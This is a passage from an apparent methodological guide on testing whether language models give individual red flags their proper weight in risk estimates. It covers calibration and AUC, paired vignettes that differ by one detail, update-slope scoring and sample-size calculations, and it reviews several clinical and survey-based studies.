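A model that falls back completely on the base rate therefore has no resolution. A model that falls back partially, with an update slope of one half, would give the two groups 7% and 27%. It still separates them, so its resolution is intact, but its reliability is worse. The table also includes a model that overreacts, with a slope of 2, and a common measure of ranking, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher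 forecast than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Update slope | Forecasts for the two groups | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (correct) | 5% and 55% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 0.75 |
| 0 (base rate for everyone) | 10% and 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 7% and 27% | 0.0083 | 0.0225 | 0.0758 | 0.75 |
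| 2 | 2% and 93% | 0.0151 | 0.0225 | 0.0826 | 0.75 |

A test needs to report both calibration and AUC, because calibration alone would miss a model that ignores the risk factor, and AUC alone would miss one that gives it half its proper weight. *CURA* (2026) points out that most studies of clinical language models concentrate on ranking, which AUC measures, and pay little attention to calibration.

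A tester can estimate the size of a model's updates, relative to the correct size, by fitting a logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's log-odds. If the model moves half as far from the base rate as it should, the fitted slope would be 2, because its log-odds need twice the spread to match the outcomes. If it moves twice as far as it should, the slope would be one half.

### Calibration within subgroups

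Even that regression can fail to detect that a model leaves out a risk factor. If a model uses age correctly but doesn't use weight loss, its forecasts vary from person to person, they are calibrated, and the regression slope is 1. But it would still give Ruth the risk of an average 62-year-old with a backache.

To find this error, the tester looks at people with weight loss separately and asks whether the forecasts match the observed rate among them. In symbols, the requirement is

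P(outcome | forecast = r, group = g) = r

for every forecast r and every group g. When the groups are numerous and overlapping, computer scientists call this multicalibration. The constant forecast of 10% fails immediately, because 55% of the people with the risk factor have the outcome. Among population tests this is the most direct one for the fault, since it compares what the model predicts for people with a red flag with what happens to them.

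Testing a model's risk estimates by group requires knowing which groups to examine and having enough people in each. Checking one personal detail at a time isn't enough, because a model's forecasts could be right on average for people with back pain, and also for people with weight loss, yet far too low for people who have both.

Cruz and colleagues checked calibration by race and found that two models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, scored Black people lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. The average differences were 0.17 and 0.13. The other models showed no gap as striking.

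### Early results from census and survey data

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models from 2023 and 2024 on data on 160,000 people, asking the income question in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the score was the probability the model assigned to the letter of one answer, relative to the other. In the numeric version, the model had to give the probability that the person earned more than $50,000. They measured calibration mainly by expected calibration error, which sorts the forecasts into ten bins and averages the absolute gap between forecast and observed rate. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison. Models that answered "above $50,000" for everyone were right 37% of the time, so the base rate is 37%.

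| Forecaster | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini, numeric | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B before post-training, multiple choice | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B after post-training, multiple choice | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| XGBoost, a statistical model fitted to 1.5 million records | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
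| 37% for everyone | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

In the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o mini ranked people well but got a slightly worse Brier score than a forecaster who knew nothing about them. Before post-training, models gave scores bunched around 50% rather than around the base rate. After post-training, they often gave scores near 0 or 1. Laubrock found the same reversal with stated base rates. Asking for a number removed most of the overconfidence in post-trained models but made their rankings slightly worse.

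*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets in medicine, finance, transport and other fields. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models. On the main task of each dataset, GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 0.24. Forecasts for a given task were often consistently too high or consistently too low, even when the model ranked cases well. In those cases the models identified the relevant traits but got the base rate wrong, which is nearly the reverse of the fault in question.

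Ren and colleagues also mention that a model sometimes gave nearly identical answers for every person in a dataset, which is exactly this fault. They used the spread of a model's answers as one way to predict how well it would do on a new task. A tester can calculate the spread without knowing any outcomes, so it is an easy first check for complete fallback. But success on one task is weak evidence of success on the next. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset.

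A related test, *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), asked models about groups rather than individuals, for example the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. It combined up to three such conditions at random, so that the answer was unlikely to appear in the training data, and kept only combinations that changed the overall figure by at least 5%. On the health questions, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) came closer to the truth than an estimate from five randomly sampled members of the group 74% of the time. Against a sample of 20, it came closer 47% of the time. This is modest knowledge for answering a question about someone with several risk factors. The same questions could also show whether a model's errors lean towards the overall average, as they would if it gave the conditions too little weight.

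### Forecasts for hospital and cancer patients

More recent studies have used patient records instead of survey answers. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B the discharge summaries of people with 11 types of cancer and asked whether each would die within 90 days. The patient died within that time in 16% of the 5,666 test records. The model predicted death for 69% of patients with one wording of the question and 36% with another. Adding five other patients' summaries and outcomes to the prompt reduced the predicted rate to 18%.

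Accuracy rose from 47% to 75% to 83%, but the AUC fell from 0.86 with the better wording to 0.82 with examples of similar patients and 0.81 with examples of patients chosen at random. The examples mainly changed how often the model predicted death, which followed the number of deaths among the patients it was shown. This brought its predictions closer to the right base rate without helping it tell which patients were more likely to die.

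Accuracy is an especially poor measure here because it can reward ignoring differences between patients. Predicting survival for every patient would have been right 84% of the time, more often than the model was with examples. The Brier score has a similar problem. It improved from 0.227 to 0.144 when Zhan and colleagues added the similar patients, but giving everyone the death rate for their type of cancer would have scored about 0.13. A forecast that ignored the summaries would therefore have beaten a model that used them and ranked patients well. The reliability and resolution terms need to be reported separately because a tester who saw only the total score would draw the wrong conclusion.

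Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, found the same combination of good ranking and poor scale in a 9-billion-parameter model that gives probabilities without generating text. For deaths in hospital its AUC was 0.926, slightly above XGBoost's 0.902, but its calibration error was 0.286. An adjustment with two parameters, fitted to between 50 and 200 patients with known outcomes, cut the error to 0.007 and left the ranking unchanged. Nearly all of the miscalibration was therefore a matter of scale. (Lee and colleagues had adapted the model using notes from the same hospital database that supplied the test patients, which may have helped it rank them.)

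Frontier models are worse at ranking patients by expected survival than at estimating the typical outcome. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, wrote short descriptions of patients with five types of cancer from two cohorts and asked GPT-5.6-Sol for each patient's chance of being alive at half-year intervals up to ten years. They compared its estimates with those of random survival forests, statistical models trained on other patients from the same cohorts. For several cancers, GPT-5.6-Sol's average error in survival time was within 10% of the trained model's. For prostate cancer in one cohort, its error was smaller, at 5.5 years against 6.6. Yet it ranked patients less accurately than the trained model for every cancer in both cohorts. In that same prostate group, it ordered pairs of patients correctly 75% of the time,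 compared with 82% for the trained model.

This pattern is what one would expect from a model that leans on the typical patient, but it isn't proof. A low ranking score can also come from giving details the wrong relative weights, and halving every weight would not change the ranking. The trained models also had the advantage of learning from each cohort. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues removed groups of details from the descriptions of lung cancer patients in one cohort, GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was 2.39 years with only the stage and progression of the disease, compared with 2.35 years with the full descriptions. The other details barely improved its estimates, either because it made little use of them or because they held little further information.

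Simple fitted models are still hard for language models to outperform. *PhenoBench* (Sapir, Diament and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on data from people in a large health study. The models had to use measurements covering age, sex, body mass index, blood tests and glucose monitoring to predict other measurements. They outperformed a basic linear model fitted to the same information in only 8 of 304 comparisons. In *TRIAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 7 and 47 points out of 100 below a specialised model on two sets of hospital records. The measure gives particular weight to finding the people who have a rare outcome.

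These results concern long lists of measurements more than the one or two striking facts that people tend to mention to a chatbot. They show that recent models extract less information from personal details than the details contain, but not that the models consistently stay too close to the base rate. To show that, a study would need to report the regression slope or calibration within risk groups.

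### GPT-4 and clinicians

A model's estimates can differ from the published evidence and still be more accurate than a doctor's. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians who had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test in five short cases. Each case had a reference answer based on published evidence. GPT-4 answered each case 100 times. The table gives the median estimates before the test and after a positive result for the four cases about real diseases.

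| Case | Reference range | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3%, then 3–9% | 1%, then 8% | 5%, then 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4%, then 2–11% | 3%, then 69% | 10%, then 70% |
| Pneumonia | 25–42%, then 46–65% | 72%, then 95% | 80%, then 95% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1%, then 0–8% | 26%, then 90% | 20%, then 80% |

Converting the medians to odds separates errors about the base rate from errors about the evidence. In the breast cancer case, the clinicians multiplied the odds by 19, within the range of 15 to 33 that the reference figures imply. They ended at 50% because they had started far too high. GPT-4 started closer to the truth and multiplied the odds by about 9, so it gave the test too little weight. In the heart case it did the opposite, multiplying the odds by about 70 when the reference figures imply a factor of 2 or 3. The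 same model could thus underreact to one test and greatly overreact to another. (These factors are rough, since they come from rounded medians.)

The fifth case was a word problem with the numbers supplied. GPT-4's median answer after a positive result was 2%, which was correct, while the clinicians' was 95%. After negative results, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians in all five cases. Part of that advantage came from comparing 100 runs of one model with 553 different people, whose answers varied more. The patient in the urinary case had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms of infection. The question misleadingly called this an infection, and GPT-4 apparently accepted the label. Since GPT-4 is several generations old, the study is better evidence about the method than about current assistants.

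### The analogy with simulated survey respondents

Market researchers and social scientists sometimes create an artificial population by repeatedly asking a model to answer a survey as if it were a person of a given age, sex and background. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, found that such a population can match the overall answers to each question without resembling the individuals who gave them. This looks similar to a forecast that is calibrated overall but gives little information about any one person.

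One study used six language models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to generate artificial respondents' answers to 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents. It measured the distance from each real respondent to the most similar artificial one, then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for real respondents compared with each other. A ratio of 1 means that the artificial population covers real people as well as another sample of real people would. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A simple program that drew each answer independently from the real distribution for that question, ignoring how answers were related, did better on both surveys, with 1.16 and 1.25. Stronger models and more reasoning brought some scores near or below that level, but no setting did as well as a statistical model that also accounted for how pairs of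 answers were related, which scored 1.04 and 1.09. Correcting the language models' answers to match the real distribution for each question did not close the gap with that statistical model.

The analogy supports the point that agreement in the totals does not establish agreement for individuals, but it is weaker as evidence about advice. The simulated respondents were based on a few demographic facts, none as informative as a red flag, and the task was to produce believable combinations of opinions, not to estimate a risk. The two simple comparison programs had also been trained on the same respondents used to score them.

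Some models in Kumagae and Kaneko's study gave answers that clustered around common profiles, but others produced combinations of answers unlike any real respondent's. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports a similar split among models simulating mental-health patients. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini varied about half as much as those of the real population, while answers from GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash varied about as much as the real population's.

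### When the question is at fault

A model can appear to ignore a person's details because it answered a different question from the one the tester intended. For example, in *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of simulated experts, run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, estimate the damage from ransomware attacks. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted the amount given that a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two numbers and the average over all successful attacks. When the researchers asked explicitly for the amount among those who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median.

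Questions about health can be ambiguous in the same way. "What is the risk of dying from pancreatic cancer at 62?" could refer to any 62-year-old or to one who has the disease. In "How likely is cancer in someone like Ruth?", "someone like Ruth" could mean women of her age or people with her symptoms, and the question could be about cancer now or within the next ten years. A model that answers with the population figure has not necessarily underweighted individual risk factors. Before counting such an answer as fallback, the tester should restate the question, specifying the group, outcome and period, and see whether the answer changes. Renda and colleagues wanted figures for whole groups and said so in their prompt.

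Units can cause the same trouble. One task in *PhenoBench* asked for the width of arteries in the eye, which the study had recorded in pixels. The medical literature uses micrometres, and the prompt gave no way to convert between the two. Every model answered on roughly the scale of micrometres, so the errors were huge and had little to do with how well the models understood the individual patients.

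Rounding matters most for rare conditions. In the numeric version of their test, Cruz and colleagues read only two digits after the decimal point, so the smallest risk above zero was 1%. That is precise enough for income, but it would round both a base rate of 0.1% and a raised risk of 0.4% to 0, so the detail that raised the risk would seem to have no effect. Words such as "unlikely" are even less precise. Estimating a risk by sampling has a similar limit. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) considers a program that simulates each patient's future 100 times and counts how often a disease appears. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone at ten times the average risk would get a higher score than an average person only 9.4% of the time. Both would usually score zero, so the risk factor would appear to make no difference to the program's estimate.

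A model's confidence in its answer differs from the probability of the event. A model can be 99% sure that Ruth's risk of cancer is about 5%. Asked whether she has cancer, yes or no, a model trained to choose the right option may put nearly all of its probability on "no", because that is the best single answer at any risk below 50%. This may be why post-trained models gave such extreme scores to the multiple-choice questions about income. *MedJev*'s confidence on medical exam questions was well calibrated, with errors of 0.03 to 0.06, but its error on the risk of death was 0.286. Good calibration on exam questions therefore doesn't show that a model's risk estimates are right. Even an accurate estimate may not determine what the model recommends. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests that link directly.

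## Writing paired cases that differ by one red flag

Real patients who have lost weight also differ in other ways from those who have not, so population data rarely show how a model responds to the weight loss itself. A paired test shows this by using two vignettes (short written cases) that are identical except for one detail, as Ann's and Ruth's questions are, and measuring how much the model's answer changes. The pair is fairly easy to write, but the tester must also work out how much the answer should change, which is harder.

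### Choosing a detail whose effect is known

Systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy collect likelihood ratios from studies of real patients. A validated risk calculator, a formula fitted to one set of patients and checked on another, can be more convenient. The tester enters the same person with and without the detail, and the difference between the two risks in log-odds is the correct update. A large cohort also gives both risks if it includes enough people with the detail and enough without it. If none of these sources exists, the tester can ask a panel of experts, but their ratings are more reliable for the direction of an update than for its size.

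A clinical guideline gives the correct advice for each case without giving a risk. Under NICE's guideline, a 55-year-old whose only symptom is an unexplained cough should have an urgent chest X-ray if they have ever smoked. Someone who has never smoked needs a second symptom, such as fatigue or chest pain, so changing one sentence about smoking changes the correct advice. Similarly, a person whose only symptom is rectal bleeding should be offered a stool test at 50 but not at 49. Ages of 35 and 62 would make a fairer pair, because the risk at 49 and 50 is almost the same, and a model that gave both people the same advice would not be failing to account for age.

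If the tester uses NICE's 3% threshold for urgent cancer referrals, the cancer risk should be well below 3% in one case, such as 0.5%, and well above it in the other, such as 10%.

### Many traditional red flags are weak

Taking the details of a back pain case from a standard list of red flags would be a mistake. Downie, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Red flags to screen for malignancy and fracture*, found 14 studies covering 53 red flags for cancer or fracture of the spine. Many of the flags that guidelines recommend barely changed the probability of either condition, or had never been studied. Eight guidelines together endorsed 26 red flags for fracture and 27 for cancer, and no two had the same list. Verhagen, Downie and colleagues state their conclusion about cancer in the title of their 2017 review, *Most red flags for malignancy in low back pain guidelines lack empirical support*.

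The table gives likelihood ratios from several reviews. The ratios for weight loss and night pain are calculated from the published accuracy figures. The fracture figures come from *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures* (2023), a systematic review published by Cochrane. The cancer figures come from *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies*, by Notarangelo, Margelli and colleagues (2025), and from an older review, *Screening for malignancy in low back pain patients*, by Henschke, Maher and Refshauge.

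| Detail in someone with back pain | Condition | Likelihood ratio | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age over 50 | Spinal cancer | 1.06 | Notarangelo and colleagues |
| Night pain | Spinal cancer | 1.1 | Notarangelo and colleagues |
| Unexplained weight loss | Spinal cancer | 1.9 | Notarangelo and colleagues |
| History of cancer | Spinal cancer | 7.25 | Notarangelo and colleagues |
| History of cancer | Spinal cancer | 23.7 | Henschke and colleagues |
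| History of cancer and weight loss | Spinal cancer | 10.25 | Notarangelo and colleagues |
| Age over 70 | Spinal fracture | 11.2 | Cochrane |
| Injury, such as a fall | Spinal fracture | 1.9 to 12.9 | Cochrane |
| Use of corticosteroid drugs | Spinal fracture | 4.0 to 48.5 | Cochrane |

These reviews concern cancer in the spine, whereas NICE's figure for weight loss covers cancer anywhere in the body, so the weak result for weight loss does not contradict NICE's advice about Ruth. A tester has to choose the outcome before looking up the ratio.

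A history of cancer is clearly informative, but the reviews disagree about how informative, probably because spinal cancer is rare even in large studies. The six family-practice studies in Cochrane's *Physician use of red flags to screen for cancer* included over 6,600 patients with back pain, of whom 21 had a tumour, so a few patients more or less could change a ratio considerably. Cancer history and weight loss also overlap as evidence. Multiplying their separate ratios, 7.25 and 1.9, gives about 14, but the measured ratio for people with both was 10.25.

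A detail with this kind of uncertainty can still be used if the test asks for advice. From the 0.5% base rate that Downie and colleagues use for family practice, a likelihood ratio of 7.25 raises the risk to 3.5% and a ratio of 23.7 raises it to 10.6%. Both exceed 3%, so the advice should change, even though a tester couldn't insist on an exact risk. Corticosteroids are a worse choice because their ratio of 4.0 comes from a study with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 79, so the drugs may not raise the risk at all.

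### When a published ratio does not fit the case

Researchers measure likelihood ratios in particular groups of patients. A tester who writes a more specific case and applies one of these ratios to a starting risk suited to that person may count some evidence twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people with backache are old and half are young, with cancer rates of 1.9% and 0.1%, and that 90% of the old and 10% of the young have grey hair, whether or not they have cancer. In the whole group, grey hair has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 for cancer, because most of the people with cancer are old. But once a person's age is known, grey hair doesn't change the risk. A tester who multiplied the odds for an old person by 1.7 would get a risk of 3.2% instead of 1.9%, and would mark a model wrong for not treating grey hair as a reason to refer someone.

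Weisenthal and Chowdhry describe this mismatch for leg scans and discuss two remedies. Researchers can measure a test's accuracy separately among people with the same features. Or they can skip the likelihood ratio and estimate the final risk directly, using one formula that includes the new finding and one that leaves it out, as a risk calculator allows. If neither is available, the tester can leave out of the baseline case any features that would call for a different starting risk from that of the study population.

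### One item and its versions

Nothing in this design depends on medicine, and a household decision avoids the clinical complications. In the item below, every number is invented. The user's message reads:

"I'm leaving my house empty for two weeks in January. The stopcock is stuck, but a plumber would shut off the water and drain the pipes for £200. A burst pipe would cost me about £4,000. Is it worth paying?"

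Each version adds at most one sentence to this message. The rates are invented, so the prompt has to supply them in a set of records. Of 10,000 similar houses left empty for two weeks in January, 100 had a burst pipe. The boiler had cut out twice in the previous month in 40 of those 100 houses and in 198 of the other 9,900. These figures give a likelihood ratio of 40% divided by 2%, or 20. They also give the risk directly, since 40 of the 238 houses with such a boiler, or 16.8%, had a burst pipe. The prompt provides similar counts for the other sentences.

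If draining the pipes prevents every burst, paying is worthwhile when the risk multiplied by £4,000 is more than £200. The action threshold is therefore 5%.

| Added sentence | Found in houses with and without a burst | Likelihood ratio | Correct risk | Worth paying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 1.0% | No |
| The doorbell has cut out twice this month. | 2% and 2% | 1 | 1.0% | No |
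| The boiler passed its service this month. | 8% and 40% | 0.2 | 0.2% | No |
| The boiler is fifteen years old. | 30% and 15% | 2 | 2.0% | No |
| The boiler has cut out once this month. | 30% and 5% | 6 | 5.7% | Only just |
| The boiler has cut out twice this month. | 40% and 2% | 20 | 16.8% | Yes |

The baseline message leaves the boiler out. It does not mention that the boiler works, because that would be evidence too.

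The doorbell sentence is there because adding any sentence can change a model's answer. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, had ten open models rate the urgency of children's emergency visits on a five-level scale. Adding only that the family spoke English changed Qwen2.5-7B's rating in 19% of cases (Qwen2.5-7B is a small 2024 model). The effect of the boiler is therefore the difference between the model's answers to the boiler version and the doorbell version, which has the same length and tone of complaint.

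The serviced boiler is a protective detail that should lower the estimate, so it exposes a model that raises its estimate whenever someone mentions a boiler. The graded versions, from an old boiler to one that has failed twice, show whether the response grows with the evidence. A graded series should stay within values that people would plausibly report. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) changed one vital sign at a time in notes on intensive-care patients and drew the new values at random from ranges of severity. The "very low" range for heart rate ran from 1 to 40 beats a minute, and the one for temperature started at 70°F (21°C), so a doctor would suspect that the lowest values were typing errors.

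The tester should also write each sentence in several ways and put it at the beginning, middle and end of the message, using the same variations in every version. The detail can be implied, as in "Twice this month I've woken up to a freezing house". An implied detail is usually weaker evidence, so a somewhat smaller update can be correct. In this example, the owner might have set the timer wrongly.

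The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as cautious advice, because a model might suggest repairing the boiler before leaving, which responds to the problem just as well as paying the plumber. The message mentions the stuck stopcock because otherwise the best advice to everyone would be to turn off the water for free, whatever the details about the boiler.

An item that includes the records in the prompt is close to a word problem. Running the item again without them makes it more like a real question. The tester can no longer calculate the exact risk, but a boiler that has failed twice should still prompt more caution than a faulty doorbell.

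### Checking that nothing else changed

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues checked their edits with software that highlights every difference between two versions of a note, then read the notes themselves. The software could not have caught all the errors, because some arose earlier, when a language model extracted the vital signs and got about 5% of them wrong. Software also misses contradictions. If a tester raises the heart rate to 150 in a note that calls the patient comfortable and stable, a careful reader might doubt the number.

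People with relevant expertise therefore need to read the pairs. For *MedEinst*, a set of 5,383 paired cases covering 49 diseases, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four experienced physicians check 1,500 pairs. The physicians answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, including whether both cases were plausible, whether the edit was as small as possible and whether the text contained giveaway patterns. They approved 96.1%. A stricter check would show each physician only one version of a case and ask what they would advise. If physicians who see the red flag give the same advice as those who don't, the answer key is probably wrong. (For the boiler, heating engineers would do.)

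Checking matters most when a language model writes the edits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked models to make the smallest realistic change to a medical question that would make a different answer correct. A good edit to a dosing question changed one number from 50 to 100, which raised the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Other edits left the correct answer unchanged, changed several details at once, or asserted the new answer without giving a reason for it. The last fault would ruin a test of red flags, because a message that names the diagnosis doesn't test whether the model can infer the danger.

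A case can also reveal the answer by including information from later in the story. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, give the example of a sepsis recognition test where the record already mentions antibiotics. If Ruth's message said that her doctor had booked a scan, a model could infer that the doctor was concerned.

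### Scoring the size of an update

Suppose a model puts the risk of a burst pipe at 2% for the baseline message and at 4% once it learns that the boiler has cut out twice. The correct figures are 1% and 16.8%. In log-odds, the calculation is:

- Correct update: ln 20 = 3.00
- Model's update: ln(0.04/0.96) − ln(0.02/0.98) = 0.71
- Update slope: 0.71/3.00 = 0.24

The model doubled its estimate, but this was only about a quarter of the change it should have made.

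The model's starting rate was also wrong. It answered 2% instead of 1%, which is too high by 0.70 in log-odds. Its update then fell short by 2.28, but the high starting rate offset part of this shortfall, so the final answer was too low by 1.58. A model that started at 2% and updated correctly would have reached 29%. Its slope would be 1, but its answer would be further from the correct 16.8% in percentage points than an answer of 5%. A tester who compared only the final answers this way would therefore prefer the 5% answer, even though it underweights the detail.

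Slopes from weak details are unreliable. For the fifteen-year-old boiler, the correct update is only 0.69 in log-odds. If a model starts at 1% and answers in whole percentages, a second answer of 1%, 2% or 3% gives a slope of 0, 1.0 or 1.6. Asking how many houses out of 10,000 would have a burst pipe reduces this problem. It also makes answers of 0%, which have infinite log-odds, less likely.

It is better to use all the versions together by plotting the model's updates against the correct ones and fitting a straight line. The slope of the line is the update slope. Its height where the correct update is zero shows how much the model reacts to any added sentence, even an irrelevant one about a doorbell. If a model raised its log-odds by 0.5 for every addition and otherwise moved a quarter as far as it should, the line would have a height of 0.5 at zero and a slope of 0.25.

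### Scoring advice without numbers

When the model gives advice instead of a probability, the tester counts how often the recommendation changes when it should. Suppose the tester has 100 different pairs in which the red flag should change the advice from waiting to acting, with these results:

| Advice without the flag | Advice with the flag | Number of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Act | 40 |
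| Wait | Wait | 25 |
| Act | Act | 30 |
| Act | Wait | 5 |

The model gave both people the right advice in 40% of pairs. Only the 25 pairs in the second row fit the explanation that it fell back on the base rate. In the third row, the model was already too cautious without the red flag, so adding the flag could not make its advice more cautious. In the 65 pairs where it correctly advised waiting without the flag, it changed its advice 62% of the time when the flag was added. The tester needs to report these rows separately and also run pairs in which the advice should stay the same. The answer format matters too, since a model may answer differently when it must choose from a list than when it writes freely.

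Aljohani and colleagues tested this by adding clear danger signs to their children's cases. Qwen2.5-7B gave a more urgent rating in 86% of cases when they added that the child was actively having a seizure, and in 78% when they added new confusion. A version they had trained further on triage cases did so in 100% and 89%. Some of the unchanged ratings may have been correct, because the original case was already urgent. The test was still easy, because one added sentence mentioned that the child needed immediate help with breathing, and the prompt defined the most urgent level as needing an immediate life-saving intervention.

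### How many cases and how many runs

A model can give different answers to the same message. McKinney and colleagues recommend repeating each case, keeping the model version and settings fixed, and starting a new session each time so that earlier cases can't affect later ones. Aljohani and colleagues ran each case five times. One model, MedGemma-4B-PT, gave the same rating all five times in fewer than 4% of cases, and they dropped it from the main analysis. Repeating the baseline also shows how much change to expect by chance. If the advice differs between two runs of an identical message 10% of the time, a change in 15% of pairs is weak evidence that the red flag had any effect.

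Repeated runs are no substitute for more cases. Let s be the standard deviation of the true update slope from one case to another, and w the standard deviation between runs of the same pair. With n cases and r runs of each, the standard error of the average slope is

√(s²/n + w²/(n × r))

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 both between cases and between runs of the same case. Running 25 cases 20 times each gives a standard error of 0.10. Running 100 cases five times each takes the same 500 runs but reduces the standard error to 0.055. A tester who treated the 500 runs of the 25 cases as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.03, about a third of the correct value. Rewordings and graded versions of one story aren't independent either, because they all share its peculiarities. A simple solution is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data.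 The tester should resample whole cases, keeping all the versions and runs of each case together.

With about 100 independent cases, a percentage such as how often the advice changes when it should has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±10 percentage points. McNemar's test is the right test for comparing two models on the same cases, and it uses only the cases where exactly one model was right. Suppose model A gives the right advice to both people in 60 of 100 pairs and model B does so in 48. If A alone was right in 20 pairs and B alone in 8, the test statistic is (20 − 8)²/(20 + 8) = 5.1, and the p-value is about 0.02.

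The same quantities determine the sample size. If the models disagree in a share d of cases and their success rates differ by δ, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

(1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))²/δ²

With d = 0.28 and δ = 0.12, as in the example, the answer is 150 cases. A tester who planned only 100 would have a substantial chance of missing the difference.

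McNemar's test can also compare advice with and without the red flag, but a significant result shows only that the flag has some effect on the model's advice, and that effect may still be too small. In the table of 100 pairs, the test would compare 40 changes in the right direction with 5 in the wrong one, a difference far too large to be chance.

### Evidence from existing paired tests

*MedEinst* gives the strongest evidence so far that models underweight individual details. Chen and colleagues started with cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the features that pointed to the correct diagnosis with features of the other diagnosis and left the rest of the case unchanged. The table covers three leading models from 2025 and, for each model, includes only the cases it had diagnosed correctly before the edit.

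| Model | Correct before the edit | Of these, kept the old diagnosis | Switched to the right one | Gave some other diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

All three models kept the old diagnosis more often than they switched to the right one. Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on common patterns and overlook the evidence that distinguishes one patient from another.

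The size of the effect is less certain. Because the two diagnoses were so close before the edit, a model that chose the right one may have done so only because it already favoured that disease. Counting only the cases a model first got right selects for this bias and makes models look less responsive to the edits than they are. Running the same edits in the opposite direction, from the rival disease to the first, would show how much this matters. The edits could also replace several features at once, and the test had no version with an irrelevant change. The test also recorded only a single diagnosis, so a model whose confidence in the old diagnosis fell from 90% to 55% would count as not having updated.

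Leakage is another possible cause. McKinney and colleagues warn that published cases may have been in a model's training data, which usually makes a model look better than it is. In a paired test, leakage can make the model look worse, because a model that has memorised a case will get the original right but may repeat that answer after the edit, as if it had ignored the new detail. Chen and colleagues took their cases from a public dataset released in 2022, though they rewrote them as first-person stories. Testers can reduce the risk by writing new cases and keeping them private. They can also check for leakage by testing whether models do worse on edited published cases than on edited new ones.

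*DeVisE* also suggests that the same detail may count for less in a longer text. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS-120B (both from 2025), either the full admission note or a short list of the patient's vital signs and demographic details. They then made one vital sign better or worse and checked whether the predicted risk of death moved in the right direction. On average, it did so 88% of the time with the short list but only 67% with the full note, where guessing would give 50%. The prediction switched between survival and death in 22% of the short lists and 4% of the full notes.

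The difference in switching is hard to interpret because a full note may put a patient's risk so far from 50% that even a correct update would not change the prediction. The difference in direction is more informative, because a worse vital sign should usually raise the risk, whatever the starting risk. Some of the difference in direction may come from edits that contradicted the rest of the note. But people who ask a chatbot for advice also tend to surround the important detail with other information, so a model that passes a test made of short vignettes could still miss a red flag in a long message.

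## Choosing how the model must answer

After writing a pair of cases, a tester has to decide how the model must answer. It can give a number, a word or phrase such as "unlikely", or one letter from a list, or it can reply as it would to any user. The choice can change the result. In one experiment, a model recognised an emergency in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 runs when it could answer freely.

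### Numbers, phrases, letters and free text

Suppose a model puts Ann's risk of cancer at 0.1% and Ruth's at 4.8%. Numerical answers show the whole difference, and only they let a tester calculate an update slope. But people seldom ask a chatbot for a number, and a model that gives the right number can still give the wrong advice. A phrase such as "very unlikely" loses most of the information because it fairly describes both risks.

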